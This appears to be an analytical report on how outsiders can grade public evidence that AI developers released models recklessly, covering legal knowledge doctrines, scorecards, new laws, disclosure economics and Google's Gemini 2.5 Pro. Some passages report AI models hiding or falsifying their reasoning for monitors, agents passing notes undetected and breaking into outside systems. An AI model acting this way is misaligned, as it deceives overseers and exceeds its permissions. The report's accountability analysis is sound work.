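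In the example, the company would have lost nothing by marking the filter red. It counts as having known about the failed biological test if other developers routinely report such failures to whoever approves the release, but not if the failure became apparent only when somebody combined thousands of results from two departments and no other developer does that.

| Rule | What it asks | Did the developer know? | Main weakness |
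|---|---|---|---|
| Single employee | Did any one person know everything? | No | Rewards companies for scattering information |
| Collective knowledge | Did employees know everything between them? | Yes | Counts facts that nobody could have connected |
| Diamantis's functional account | Was it cheap and obvious to connect the facts? | Probably | Comes close to negligence |

The functional account is the most useful of these to an outsider, who may be able to find out how other developers report failed tests. Its weakness is that comparing a developer with similar companies is close to asking what a reasonable company would have done, so a badly organised developer could face a charge meant for one that knew. The comparison also excuses every developer if competition has led them all to rely on green summaries, as custom nearly excused the tugs without radios.

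Telling the two senior officials in charge of the *Challenger* launch about Thiokol's objection would have taken little effort, but they never heard about it. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy warned one of them, Arnold Aldrich, by phone that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He could have added a sentence about the O-rings, but he thought that the matter was settled and belonged at his own level.

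The executive in the example might also have preferred not to know. Courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The executive would meet both conditions if she had heard of trouble with the filter and then told the coordinator to stop sending details, but neither if she had inherited the one-page format and never thought about it.

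A critic outside the company can't tell the two versions of the summary apart without more evidence, such as an instruction, sent shortly after bad news, to simplify the reports. Without such evidence, the safest claim is that the company had the information.

### What people said about unreleased models in late 2026

Many employees at the leading AI companies were alarmed, which suggests that warnings had not become routine to them. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders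 thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Researchers and employees who did not give their names also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. This was a prediction, as both companies were still holding the models back at the time. OpenAI replied that it had new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

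Mills quotes Anthropic's head of alignment, who wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". After such statements, a leader could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger in general terms. But these statements don't show what anyone knew about a particular model when it was released.

Outside researchers were worried about how the companies used models internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune article, covered a briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI. Chan said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that internal safeguards had not been in place. OpenAI had acknowledged switching off safeguards in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had acknowledged that its models were running without the usual filters and monitoring when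 they hacked three companies.

Testers can have a good reason to switch off a filter, because they can't measure a dangerous ability if the model refuses to use it. It is harder to see why they would also need to switch off the monitoring. OpenAI's case looks more like Rasmussen's decaying defences. According to Gioino, its agents had been passing notes to each other for months before the break-in, and the monitoring that was running failed to flag this.

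OpenAI still responded better than NASA did. It paused training twice in three months after its agents escaped, whereas NASA never grounded the shuttle over the O-rings before the accident. This doesn't show that the pauses were long enough.

### Signs of drift that outsiders can see

An outsider can't sit in on the meetings, but drift leaves some public traces. The plainest is a threshold that a company rewords after a model has reached it. Safety frameworks carry dates, so anyone can compare the old version with the new one and ask whether the latest model would have passed under the old wording. A change isn't always suspicious, since the first thresholds were partly guesswork and tests improve. It is more worrying if it came after the company saw the results, and if the only new evidence is that earlier models did no harm. (A company that blames its rivals for the change is making a different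 argument.)

Exceptions are worth counting because a single waiver may be good judgement, but by the sixth in a row NASA's launch constraint had stopped restricting launches. The equivalent in a system card might be a test that staff didn't finish, or one whose unclear result they replaced with their own opinion. If the same exception appears in card after card, it has become the company's real policy, even if its written framework is stricter.

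System cards can also show a shift in the burden of proof like the one Lund described. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" is a much weaker statement than "we tested whether it can, and it can't". A company that used to make the second kind of statement and now makes the first may have started asking its safety staff to prove that a model is dangerous.

Departures of safety staff attract more attention than any other sign, and are the easiest to misread. If 15% of a company's employees leave in a normal year, a safety team of 40 will lose about six people even if nothing is wrong. If people left independently of each other, the chance of losing 12 or more would be only about 1%. But friends often leave together to start a company or follow a popular manager. What people say when they leave is more informative than how many leave, especially if they describe a particular warning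 and name the person who received it.

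## Gathering public evidence and grading it

Outsiders judging a release have plenty of evidence to read, including system cards, test results, news reports and farewell posts by people who resigned. Most of it comes from sources with a stake in how the release looks. It helps to grade each piece by how directly its source knew the facts and who decided which facts to make public. A source also deserves more trust if it would lose something by lying.

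Reliable evidence can still be irrelevant to the charge being judged. A system card is usually more reliable than an anonymous complaint, but a charge of recklessness depends on what someone at the company knew, and the complaint may be the only public evidence of that.

### Nine kinds of evidence

The order here reflects how much each kind can normally prove about a release decision, with the strongest first.

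| Evidence | Who produces it | What decides which facts come out | What it can show | What it usually can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with inside access | Independent experts | The agreed scope | Whether a company's claims match its records | Anything outside the scope |
| Legally required filing | The company | The wording of the law | What the company told officials, and when | Whether its tests were any good |
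| System card | The company | The company's own choice | Which dangers it had noticed by launch | Why it went ahead |
| Outside test | Testing organisations and governments | The access and time they get | That a model can do something dangerous | That it can't |
| Incident report | The company or a victim | What somebody noticed | That a safeguard failed | How often safeguards fail |
| Named employee | The employee | Willingness to take the risk | What that person saw and said | What the leaders thought |
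| Anonymous employee | A journalist | Who talks, and what the journalist can confirm | That some insiders were worried | How many colleagues agreed |
| Departure | The person leaving | Personal plans as well as principle | That somebody left | Why |
| Timing | Companies and the press | Which dates become public | The order of events | Motive |

An auditor with inside access can compare what a company says with its own records. Almost no evidence of this quality exists yet for AI. Investigators sometimes get similar access after a disaster, as the House committee did with Boeing's records, but by then it is too late to affect the release. Even an outside audit may be narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic's framework at the time promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had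 followed its procedures. A company with poor procedures could pass that review, much as the 737 MAX could comply with inadequate regulations.

Like a system card, a legally required filing is the company's own account, but the company doesn't choose the questions and usually risks a penalty if it lies. However, the most revealing filings may go only to officials.

In a system card, admissions deserve more trust than reassurances, because a company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product.

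Outside testers' findings rank below system cards because the testers usually see less and can't always publish what they find, even though they are more independent than the staff who write the cards. None of the 12 safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. If a tester has deep access and is free to publish, its findings should rank above the card. A dangerous result is also stronger evidence than a clean one, because one success proves that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the tester ran out of time.

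Governments are testing more models, but the public doesn't necessarily learn more as a result. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Three months later, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for vetting models before release. An outsider could therefore learn that the government had tested a model, but not what would have counted as failing.

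Incident reports are valuable because they show what happened outside a controlled test. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that the White House's AI task force told companies in October to report such incidents.

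Comparing companies' safety by how many incidents they report would be a mistake, because they can report only the incidents they notice. If one company's models escape 10 times and it catches 8 of the escapes, while another's escape 40 times and it catches 4, the first company is safer but reports twice as many escapes.

When an employee speaks under her own name, readers can check whether she was in a position to know and whether she has a grudge. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, left in 2024 and revealed that he had disagreed with its leaders over safety. But his statement was about the company's priorities and doesn't show that any particular release was careless.

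When a journalist cites an anonymous employee, readers have to trust that the journalist checked the employee's account. Dates require much less trust. They prove little by themselves and are most useful for ruling things out. For example, if an outside test finished after the launch, its result can't have influenced the decision to launch.

### The April 2025 report on OpenAI's testing

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), the newspaper's sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside. Testers had spent six months with GPT-4 before its release and found some worrying abilities only after two months. For o3, which OpenAI was about to launch, some testers had less than a week. One o3 tester called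 the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI also defended using automated tools and testing near-final versions of its models.

TechBriefly, City AM, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) all retell the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence. TechBriefly singles out the Chinese company DeepSeek as the competition behind the hurry, while City AM and The Decoder name Google, Meta and xAI.

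Eight is a good number of sources for a report like this, especially as they knew the testing first-hand. But unhappy testers are more likely to talk to a journalist than contented ones, and several of the eight may have worked on the same team. Their account would be alarming if they were most of OpenAI's testers, but if there were 200 testers, the eight could be a disgruntled minority.

City AM also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said of AI companies that "they're all in a rush". He is named, but he had left OpenAI and was talking about the whole industry, so an anonymous tester is a better source on how long people had to test o3.

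The tester who said "reckless" was probably using the word in its everyday sense. She would have known how many days she had, but may not have known what the leaders had read or whether other teams had started earlier. Her opinion would be much stronger evidence of recklessness if she had warned the leaders about a specific danger before the launch, as Boisjoly did at Thiokol. No such warning appears in the retellings.

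Arithmetic offers a partial check on OpenAI's defence. Six months is about 26 weeks, so doing the same work in one week would require tools that make testing about 26 times as fast. Automation might achieve that for a fixed list of questions, but it is less likely to help as much with finding unexpected abilities, like those that took two months to find in GPT-4. However, later testers had GPT-4's results to guide them, and much of the six months may have been spent waiting for new versions. Testing near-final versions lets the work start earlier, but OpenAI would then need to show that its last changes didn't affect the results.

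The report's sources spoke before o3 came out, so hindsight can't have influenced what they said about it.

| Claim | How well the report supports it |
|---|---|
| Some testers had only days with o3 | Well, since the sources had direct knowledge and OpenAI's published reply defended the pace |
| Testing was less thorough than for GPT-4 | Fairly well, though better tools may have made up for some of the lost time |
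| Competition was the reason | Weakly, because testers rarely see why leaders chose a date |
| o3 was dangerous | Hardly at all |
| Leaders knew of a specific danger and ignored it | Not at all |

Outside testers could strengthen the first two claims a lot by publishing the dates on which they received and returned the model, since nobody would then need to rely on anonymous sources for that information. The last claim would need different evidence, such as a dated memo to whoever approved the launch.

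### What the scorecards count

Several groups of researchers have turned companies' public documents into scores, which can save an outsider weeks of reading. Besides the Transparency Index and Stelling and colleagues' rating of safety frameworks, there is a check on promises that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Each scorecard has a different winner:

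| Scorecard | How a company earns points | Typical score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosing information | 40 out of 100 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Promising specific practices in its framework | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Publishing evidence that it kept a promise | 53% | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |

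The Transparency Index covers how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Wan and colleagues asked companies to report on their own practices. For six companies without such a report, they collected the information themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly measure how much effort a company put into taking part. The index also gives points for disclosing things like energy use, which have little to do with whether a release was safe.

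Changes over time are more revealing. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the two most open in 2023 to the two least open in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's by 14. Some of the decline reflects the harder test, but IBM scored 95, so a high score was still possible.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, rated 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and deliberately set a demanding standard. Anthropic's 34% is therefore more usefully compared with the 54% that a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion. It doesn't mean that Anthropic does a third of what a careful AI company should. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42, an Abu Dhabi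 company, write the framework that came third.

In this rating, scores for the transparency of test results range from 0 to 77%, with Anthropic at the top and OpenAI and Microsoft at 64%. These scores measure what a company's framework promises to share, not what the company has shared. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. A draft of the framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, which Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded. The final version, published in August 2025, omitted those thresholds.

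A cautious company may instead do more than it promises. Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring conduct, because they looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They left out leaks and news reports, partly for fairness, so that companies control their own scores. A company can therefore score well while people inside it are complaining to journalists.

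OpenAI ranked first in the study by Wang and colleagues, which appeared four months after the Financial Times report. The report still came too late for them to consider, and their rules would have excluded it anyway. One of their questions is whether a company has its own staff attack its models to look for weaknesses, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether this testing lasted six days or six months.

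Low scores need the same care. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had weak security, but others may have had good reason not to describe their defences publicly. Wang and colleagues accept that a company could keep a promise without publishing evidence of it.

The quotations and reasoning behind the scores are more useful for judging a release than the scores are. Stelling and colleagues published this material for all 780 of their scores, so a critic can look up exactly what a developer promised about testing and check it against the system card, the launch date and what former staff say.

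### What new rules let outsiders learn

The most ambitious plan for getting better evidence is the one Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. They want independent auditors to examine a company's models, training, use of computing power and decision records, and to interview its staff. The plan has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best outside assessments today, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors would see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

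An audit with access to decision records could show what leaders knew when they approved a release, which is the hardest question for outsiders to answer. The public might see only a summary or a redacted version, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators got the full report. A conclusion could become misleading within days or weeks if the company changed the model, so auditors would need to state the conditions under which their conclusions remained valid.

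Some of the plan's many authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, and could gain from wider auditing. To guard against auditors being too friendly to the companies they inspect, the plan proposes compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts to stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor. Its authors still think new ways of paying auditors are urgently needed to make them less dependent on those companies.

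California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Another law firm, ZwillGen, says that the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that the largest developers must update their frameworks every year and send the state assessments of catastrophic risk. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, puts the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

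For outsiders, the most useful part of SB 53 may be that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A promise that used to be voluntary can now support a legal claim, and critics have already accused OpenAI of a breach. Stelling and colleagues note that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine would be 0.2% of that revenue.

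SB 53 has other gaps. It didn't cover the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for the law's whistleblower protections. Employees without protection have more reason to stay anonymous or say nothing, which directly affects the public evidence. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks and incident reports, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares with California's.

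In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. They must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with $50 billion in turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion, so misleading the Commission could cost far more than breaking a promise in California. But most of what the Commission learns may stay confidential, and outsiders will probably hear about it only when the Commission penalises a company or publishes its reasons.

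The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on the companies to check themselves and hire others to check them. Under it, they are meant to have controls on what models can do, an internal team to test the controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

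On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to announce by then how they will introduce the controls. They are to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

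Wang and colleagues criticised the 2023 commitments because nobody set up a way to monitor them or tell the public whether companies were keeping them. The Accord's deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised, but there is no deadline for publishing an auditor's findings. By early 2027, outsiders should be able to read each company's plan for its controls and may know who its auditor is, but they might still not know what the auditor found.

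## Drawing conclusions from evidence and from silence

After grading the public evidence, a critic still has to decide what it proves as a whole and what to infer from documents the company never published. Economists have worked out when it would be right to treat a missing safety report as a confession, and experiments suggest that people are usually not suspicious enough of such silence.

### Why silence can mean the worst

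Suppose five companies each sell an AI model, and each model has a different safety score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each company knows its own score and can publish it for free or keep quiet, but it can't lie. Customers know these rules and pay more for models they believe are safer.

If all five companies kept quiet, customers would assume the average, which is 3. But this can't last:

1. The company with a 5 publishes, because customers are treating it as a 3. The average of the four silent companies falls to 2.5.
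2. The company with a 4 publishes, and the average of the remaining three falls to 2.
3. The company with a 3 publishes, which leaves an average of 1.5.
4. The company with a 2 publishes, so the only silent company is the one with a 1.

Economists call this unravelling. Customers who follow the reasoning treat any silent company as a 1, which gives all the others a reason to publish. The argument holds only if disclosure is cheap and customers can check it. Customers must also be suspicious of silence, because if they kept treating silent companies as a 3, companies with a 1 or a 2 would gain by staying silent.

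In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested whether people are that suspicious. At a Harvard Business School laboratory, 324 people, most of them undergraduates, played 45 rounds of a game in pairs. In each round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for a closer guess, and senders earned more for a higher one. In theory, senders with a 2 or higher should report it, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing.

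| Secret number | How often senders reported it | Share of all hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 3% |
| 4 | 94% | 3% |
| 3 | 81% | 10% |
| 2 | 44% | 32% |
| 1 | 11% | 51% |

Senders hid most of the low numbers and some of the middling ones. A hidden number tended to be low, but it was a 1 only about half the time.

Receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders hid a number. Without being told the true number after each round, they guessed about 2.3 on average for hidden numbers, which actually averaged about 1.8. Senders with a 2 therefore did slightly better by hiding it, and they seemed to realise this, since their predictions of receivers' guesses were accurate on average.

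Paying receivers ten times as much didn't noticeably improve their guesses, and neither did showing them how often senders had reported each number. They learned only when they saw the true number after every round. In the last 15 rounds, that group's guesses averaged 1.50 for hidden numbers that averaged 1.46.

People who read about AI models rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them what a missing report would have contained. A company may therefore lose less by keeping quiet than the theory predicts.

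The experiment also shows how to measure how strong silence is as evidence. Senders with a 1 or a 2 kept quiet 72% of the time, compared with 10% for senders with higher numbers, so those with low numbers were about seven times as likely to stay silent. This figure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio should be much lower for a missing safety report, because companies can have reasons for silence that Jin and colleagues deliberately kept out of their game.

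### Innocent and guilty reasons for silence

Security is the best innocent reason for silence, since some test results could help people build a weapon. Test results can also reveal trade secrets, such as how the company trained the model. Lawyers may advise silence because plaintiffs can quote a frank report in court. Jin and colleagues mention a theory that a drug company worried about lawsuits will stay quiet about its products' risks, and may withhold good news as well. Another theory is that a company with good results today keeps them private to avoid having to explain its silence when later results are worse.

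AI companies have written some of these reasons into their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to be open about how they assess risks. Nolan and Kahn (2025) explain in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the companies can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They are still supposed to share the details with their home governments.

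These reasons justify withholding details much better than they justify withholding basic facts. An attacker learns nothing useful from the date a test finished or the name of the organisation that ran it. A critic can therefore learn more by asking a narrow question than by waiting for a report. As in the experiment, the company certainly knows the answer and could give it with almost no effort, so a refusal is more suspicious than a missing document.

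A company is to blame for its silence when it has nothing to report because it avoided finding out. Jin and colleagues cite a theory that sellers may choose not to collect data about quality so that nobody can demand it later. When sellers do this, the reasoning behind unravelling no longer holds, even if customers are as suspicious as they should be.

Suppose there are ten companies. Five have tested their models and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The other five haven't tested, but their models would score 3 on average. Customers can't tell an untested company from one hiding a bad result. The companies with a 3, 4 or 5 publish. That leaves seven silent companies with an average of 18/7, or about 2.6, so the company with a 2 gains by staying silent.

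To solve this problem, outsiders need to know which companies have run tests. A law requiring certain tests, or just a public list of the tests a company has run, would make the remaining silence much easier to interpret. More suspicion won't help, because most of the silent companies have nothing to report.

### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published no model card. Google first offered the model to paying subscribers. It opened the model to all Gemini app users that Saturday, according to 9to5Google's *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*.

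Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports on major new models, and made similar promises to the G7 and in Seoul. When Nolan and Kahn asked about the missing card, a spokesperson replied on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to TIME's later summary, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the next day that this was an "experimental" release to gather feedback, that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a card when the model went into full production.

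Google called the product "experimental" when it had just offered it to hundreds of millions of people. The label is reasonable for a trial with a few thousand volunteers, but it poorly describes a release this large, and it did not reduce the number of people who could misuse the model.

| Date in 2025 | What Google made public |
|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, for subscribers |
| 29 March | The model, for all free users |
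| 16 April | A short model card |
| 28 April | A further 17 pages, with results of specific safety tests |
| Late June | A longer technical report |
| August | The names of some outside testers |

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (version of 16 April 2025) compares the model with five rival models on a dozen benchmarks. Its list of safety work includes tests under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe dangers, but the card gives no results from them. The main safety limitations it lists are that the model refuses too many harmless requests and can sound "preachy".

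Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report his two possible explanations for the missing results: Google might not have finished testing, or it might have finished and adopted a policy of holding results back until the full launch. Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

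The later documents don't settle which explanation is right. Doshi's statement and the card both fit the second. In the card, Google wrote that a range of tests took place before release and listed the Framework tests among the types it used, but it didn't say when each test ended. However, a policy of waiting for full production doesn't explain why Google published a card in April, while it still called the model a preview. Perhaps the criticism changed Google's mind. The results came out 34 days after the launch, which could mean the tests finished late or Google was slow to write them up.

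In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had checked the model. Google then told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

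Google had been silent about two things, and suspicion proved more justified for one than for the other. The test results, when they appeared, were middling. Google reported "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, but not to a dangerous level. Anyone who had assumed the worst in March was probably too harsh, though the assessment was Google's own. Silence about middling results fits the experiment, in which nearly a fifth of senders with a 3 hid it.

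In April, Google didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. The question was narrow, and Google had no obvious security reason to avoid it. The answer it gave in August was worse than the silence, because it means that the British tests can't have influenced the decision to launch.

Late cards were also common at the time. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, and it decided not to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. So in 2025 a missing card did little to distinguish careless companies from careful ones. That makes it weaker evidence against Google, but it doesn't excuse Google, just as the other tugs' lack of radios didn't excuse the owner of the *T. J. Hooper*.

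Google has since become more open. Google DeepMind, its AI division, now says it gives full test results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards, and it has published such a report for Gemini 3 Pro. The criticism may have helped, but new laws were also on the way.

### What courts do when evidence is missing

Accident victims, like outside critics of an AI company, often lack evidence that the other side holds. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and injured a man in the street. He couldn't show what anyone inside had done wrong. The judge ruled that he didn't have to, because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

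The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 417. Special Doctrines* (2025), a standard instruction for juries, requires the victim to prove that:

- the harm ordinarily wouldn't have happened unless someone was negligent;
- only the defendant controlled whatever caused it;
- the victim's own voluntary actions didn't contribute.

If the victim proves all of this and the defendant offers no evidence in reply, a California jury must find negligence. If the defendant produces evidence that could support a finding in its favour, the presumption of negligence disappears. The jury then weighs all the evidence as usual, though it can still infer carelessness from the accident. In practice, the rule puts pressure on the defendant to explain what happened.

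Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that the same reasoning works for machines whose software is hard to interpret. California recorded at least 120 accidents involving self-driving cars between 2014 and September 2018, and in 86 of them the car was driving itself. Investigators could decide who was at fault every time without reading the software, because the cars' sensors had recorded what happened. They blamed the automated system in only two of the 86. None of these decisions formally relied on *res ipsa loquitur*, but Casey thinks courts could adopt it. If the cause of a crash remained unknown, the manufacturer would then have to produce evidence that it was not at fault or risk having to pay.

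The argument is harder to apply to a frontier model. People have seen enough car crashes to know which kinds usually involve carelessness, but they have little experience of what goes wrong with AI models when a developer takes proper care. The developer may also not have been in control, because a user may have tricked the model into misbehaving or a business customer may have removed a safeguard. Control is clearer in the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, since OpenAI was running the agents itself, but a court would still have to decide whether such break-ins ordinarily happen without negligence. An AI developer also usually keeps the records of what its model did, whereas California makes self-driving car companies report crashes publicly.

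The doctrine applies only after an accident, so outsiders can't use it to judge a release that was dangerous but harmed nobody. It also supports only a finding of negligence. A falling barrel is good evidence that someone was careless, but it can't show whether the owner knew the rope was frayed.

The other legal tool, adverse inference, lets a court assume that evidence a party has hidden or destroyed would have hurt its case. In *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith to be valued. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. The boy sued, and the goldsmith didn't produce the stones. The judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality and set damages accordingly.

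This is close to the reasoning behind unravelling, since the goldsmith would have produced the stones if they had been poor. But modern courts draw this inference cautiously. When a party to an American federal case loses electronic records it should have kept, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to that party only after finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of them and wasn't just careless.

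A critic outside court should be just as cautious. A company has no general duty to send her its test results, so not sharing them isn't like the goldsmith's failure to produce the stones. The comparison is closer if the company promised to publish them, as Google had, and closer still if it published a result and then removed it. Adverse inference doesn't help if the company never ran the test, because there is no result to hide.

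### Adding up the evidence

Most of the evidence about a release is weaker than a falling barrel, but several weak pieces can add up to a strong case. Probability theory has a standard way to combine them. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

Suppose a company releases a new model to its business customers. According to news stories, the company cut testing from ten weeks to two, customers received no system card, and some testers complained. A critic wants to know whether the release was grossly careless, meaning the company fell far short of reasonable care.

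Suppose she thinks that 20% of comparable releases are grossly careless. Before reading the stories, her odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. She then estimates how often each piece of evidence would turn up:

| Evidence | If the release was grossly careless | If it wasn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened testing | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Missing card | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Testers' complaints | 30% | 10% | 3 |

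Multiplying 0.25 by 2, 1.5 and 3 gives odds of 2.25. She converts the odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, and 2.25/3.25 is 69%. Gross carelessness has gone from unlikely to likely, even though no single piece of evidence would have raised its probability above 50%.

This multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the critic discovers that all three stories came from one unhappy tester, who told several journalists about the short tests, the missing card and the complaints. The critic then has only one leak and should count it once. If she gives it the highest of the three ratios, 3, the odds are 0.75 and the probability is 43%, so gross carelessness is no longer more likely than not.

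Evidence can also overlap when the sources are separate. Testers tend to complain when their time is cut, even if the company had a good reason for cutting it. Once the critic knows about the short tests, the complaints should surprise her less. If this lowers the complaints' ratio from 3 to 2, the answer is 60%.

Recklessness also requires that somebody knew about the risk. Suppose that, if the release was grossly careless, there is a 60% chance that the company's leaders knew. The probability of recklessness is then 60% of 69%, or about 41%. So the same evidence can make gross carelessness more likely than not without doing the same for recklessness. To bring recklessness above 50%, the critic would have to raise that 60% to at least 73%. A dated warning to the person who approved the release might do that, but more articles about short tests would not.

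### How far to trust the result

All of these numbers are invented, and a critic judging a real release would have to guess many of hers. The 20% should come from past releases that investigators later examined in full, but there are almost no such releases. The likelihood ratios should come from comparing careful releases with careless ones, but someone would first have to sort them. Past behaviour gives some guidance on the ratio for the missing card. So many developers published late or not at all in 2025 that a ratio much above 1.5 would have been hard to defend. Now that California's SB 53 requires transparency reports, careful frontier developers should rarely omit them. If 20% of grossly careless releases lacked a report and 5% of the others did, the ratio would be 4.

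The starting point makes a large difference:

| Starting probability of gross carelessness | Three separate sources | One leak | Recklessness, with three separate sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| 20% | 69% | 43% | 41% |
| 30% | 79% | 56% | 48% |

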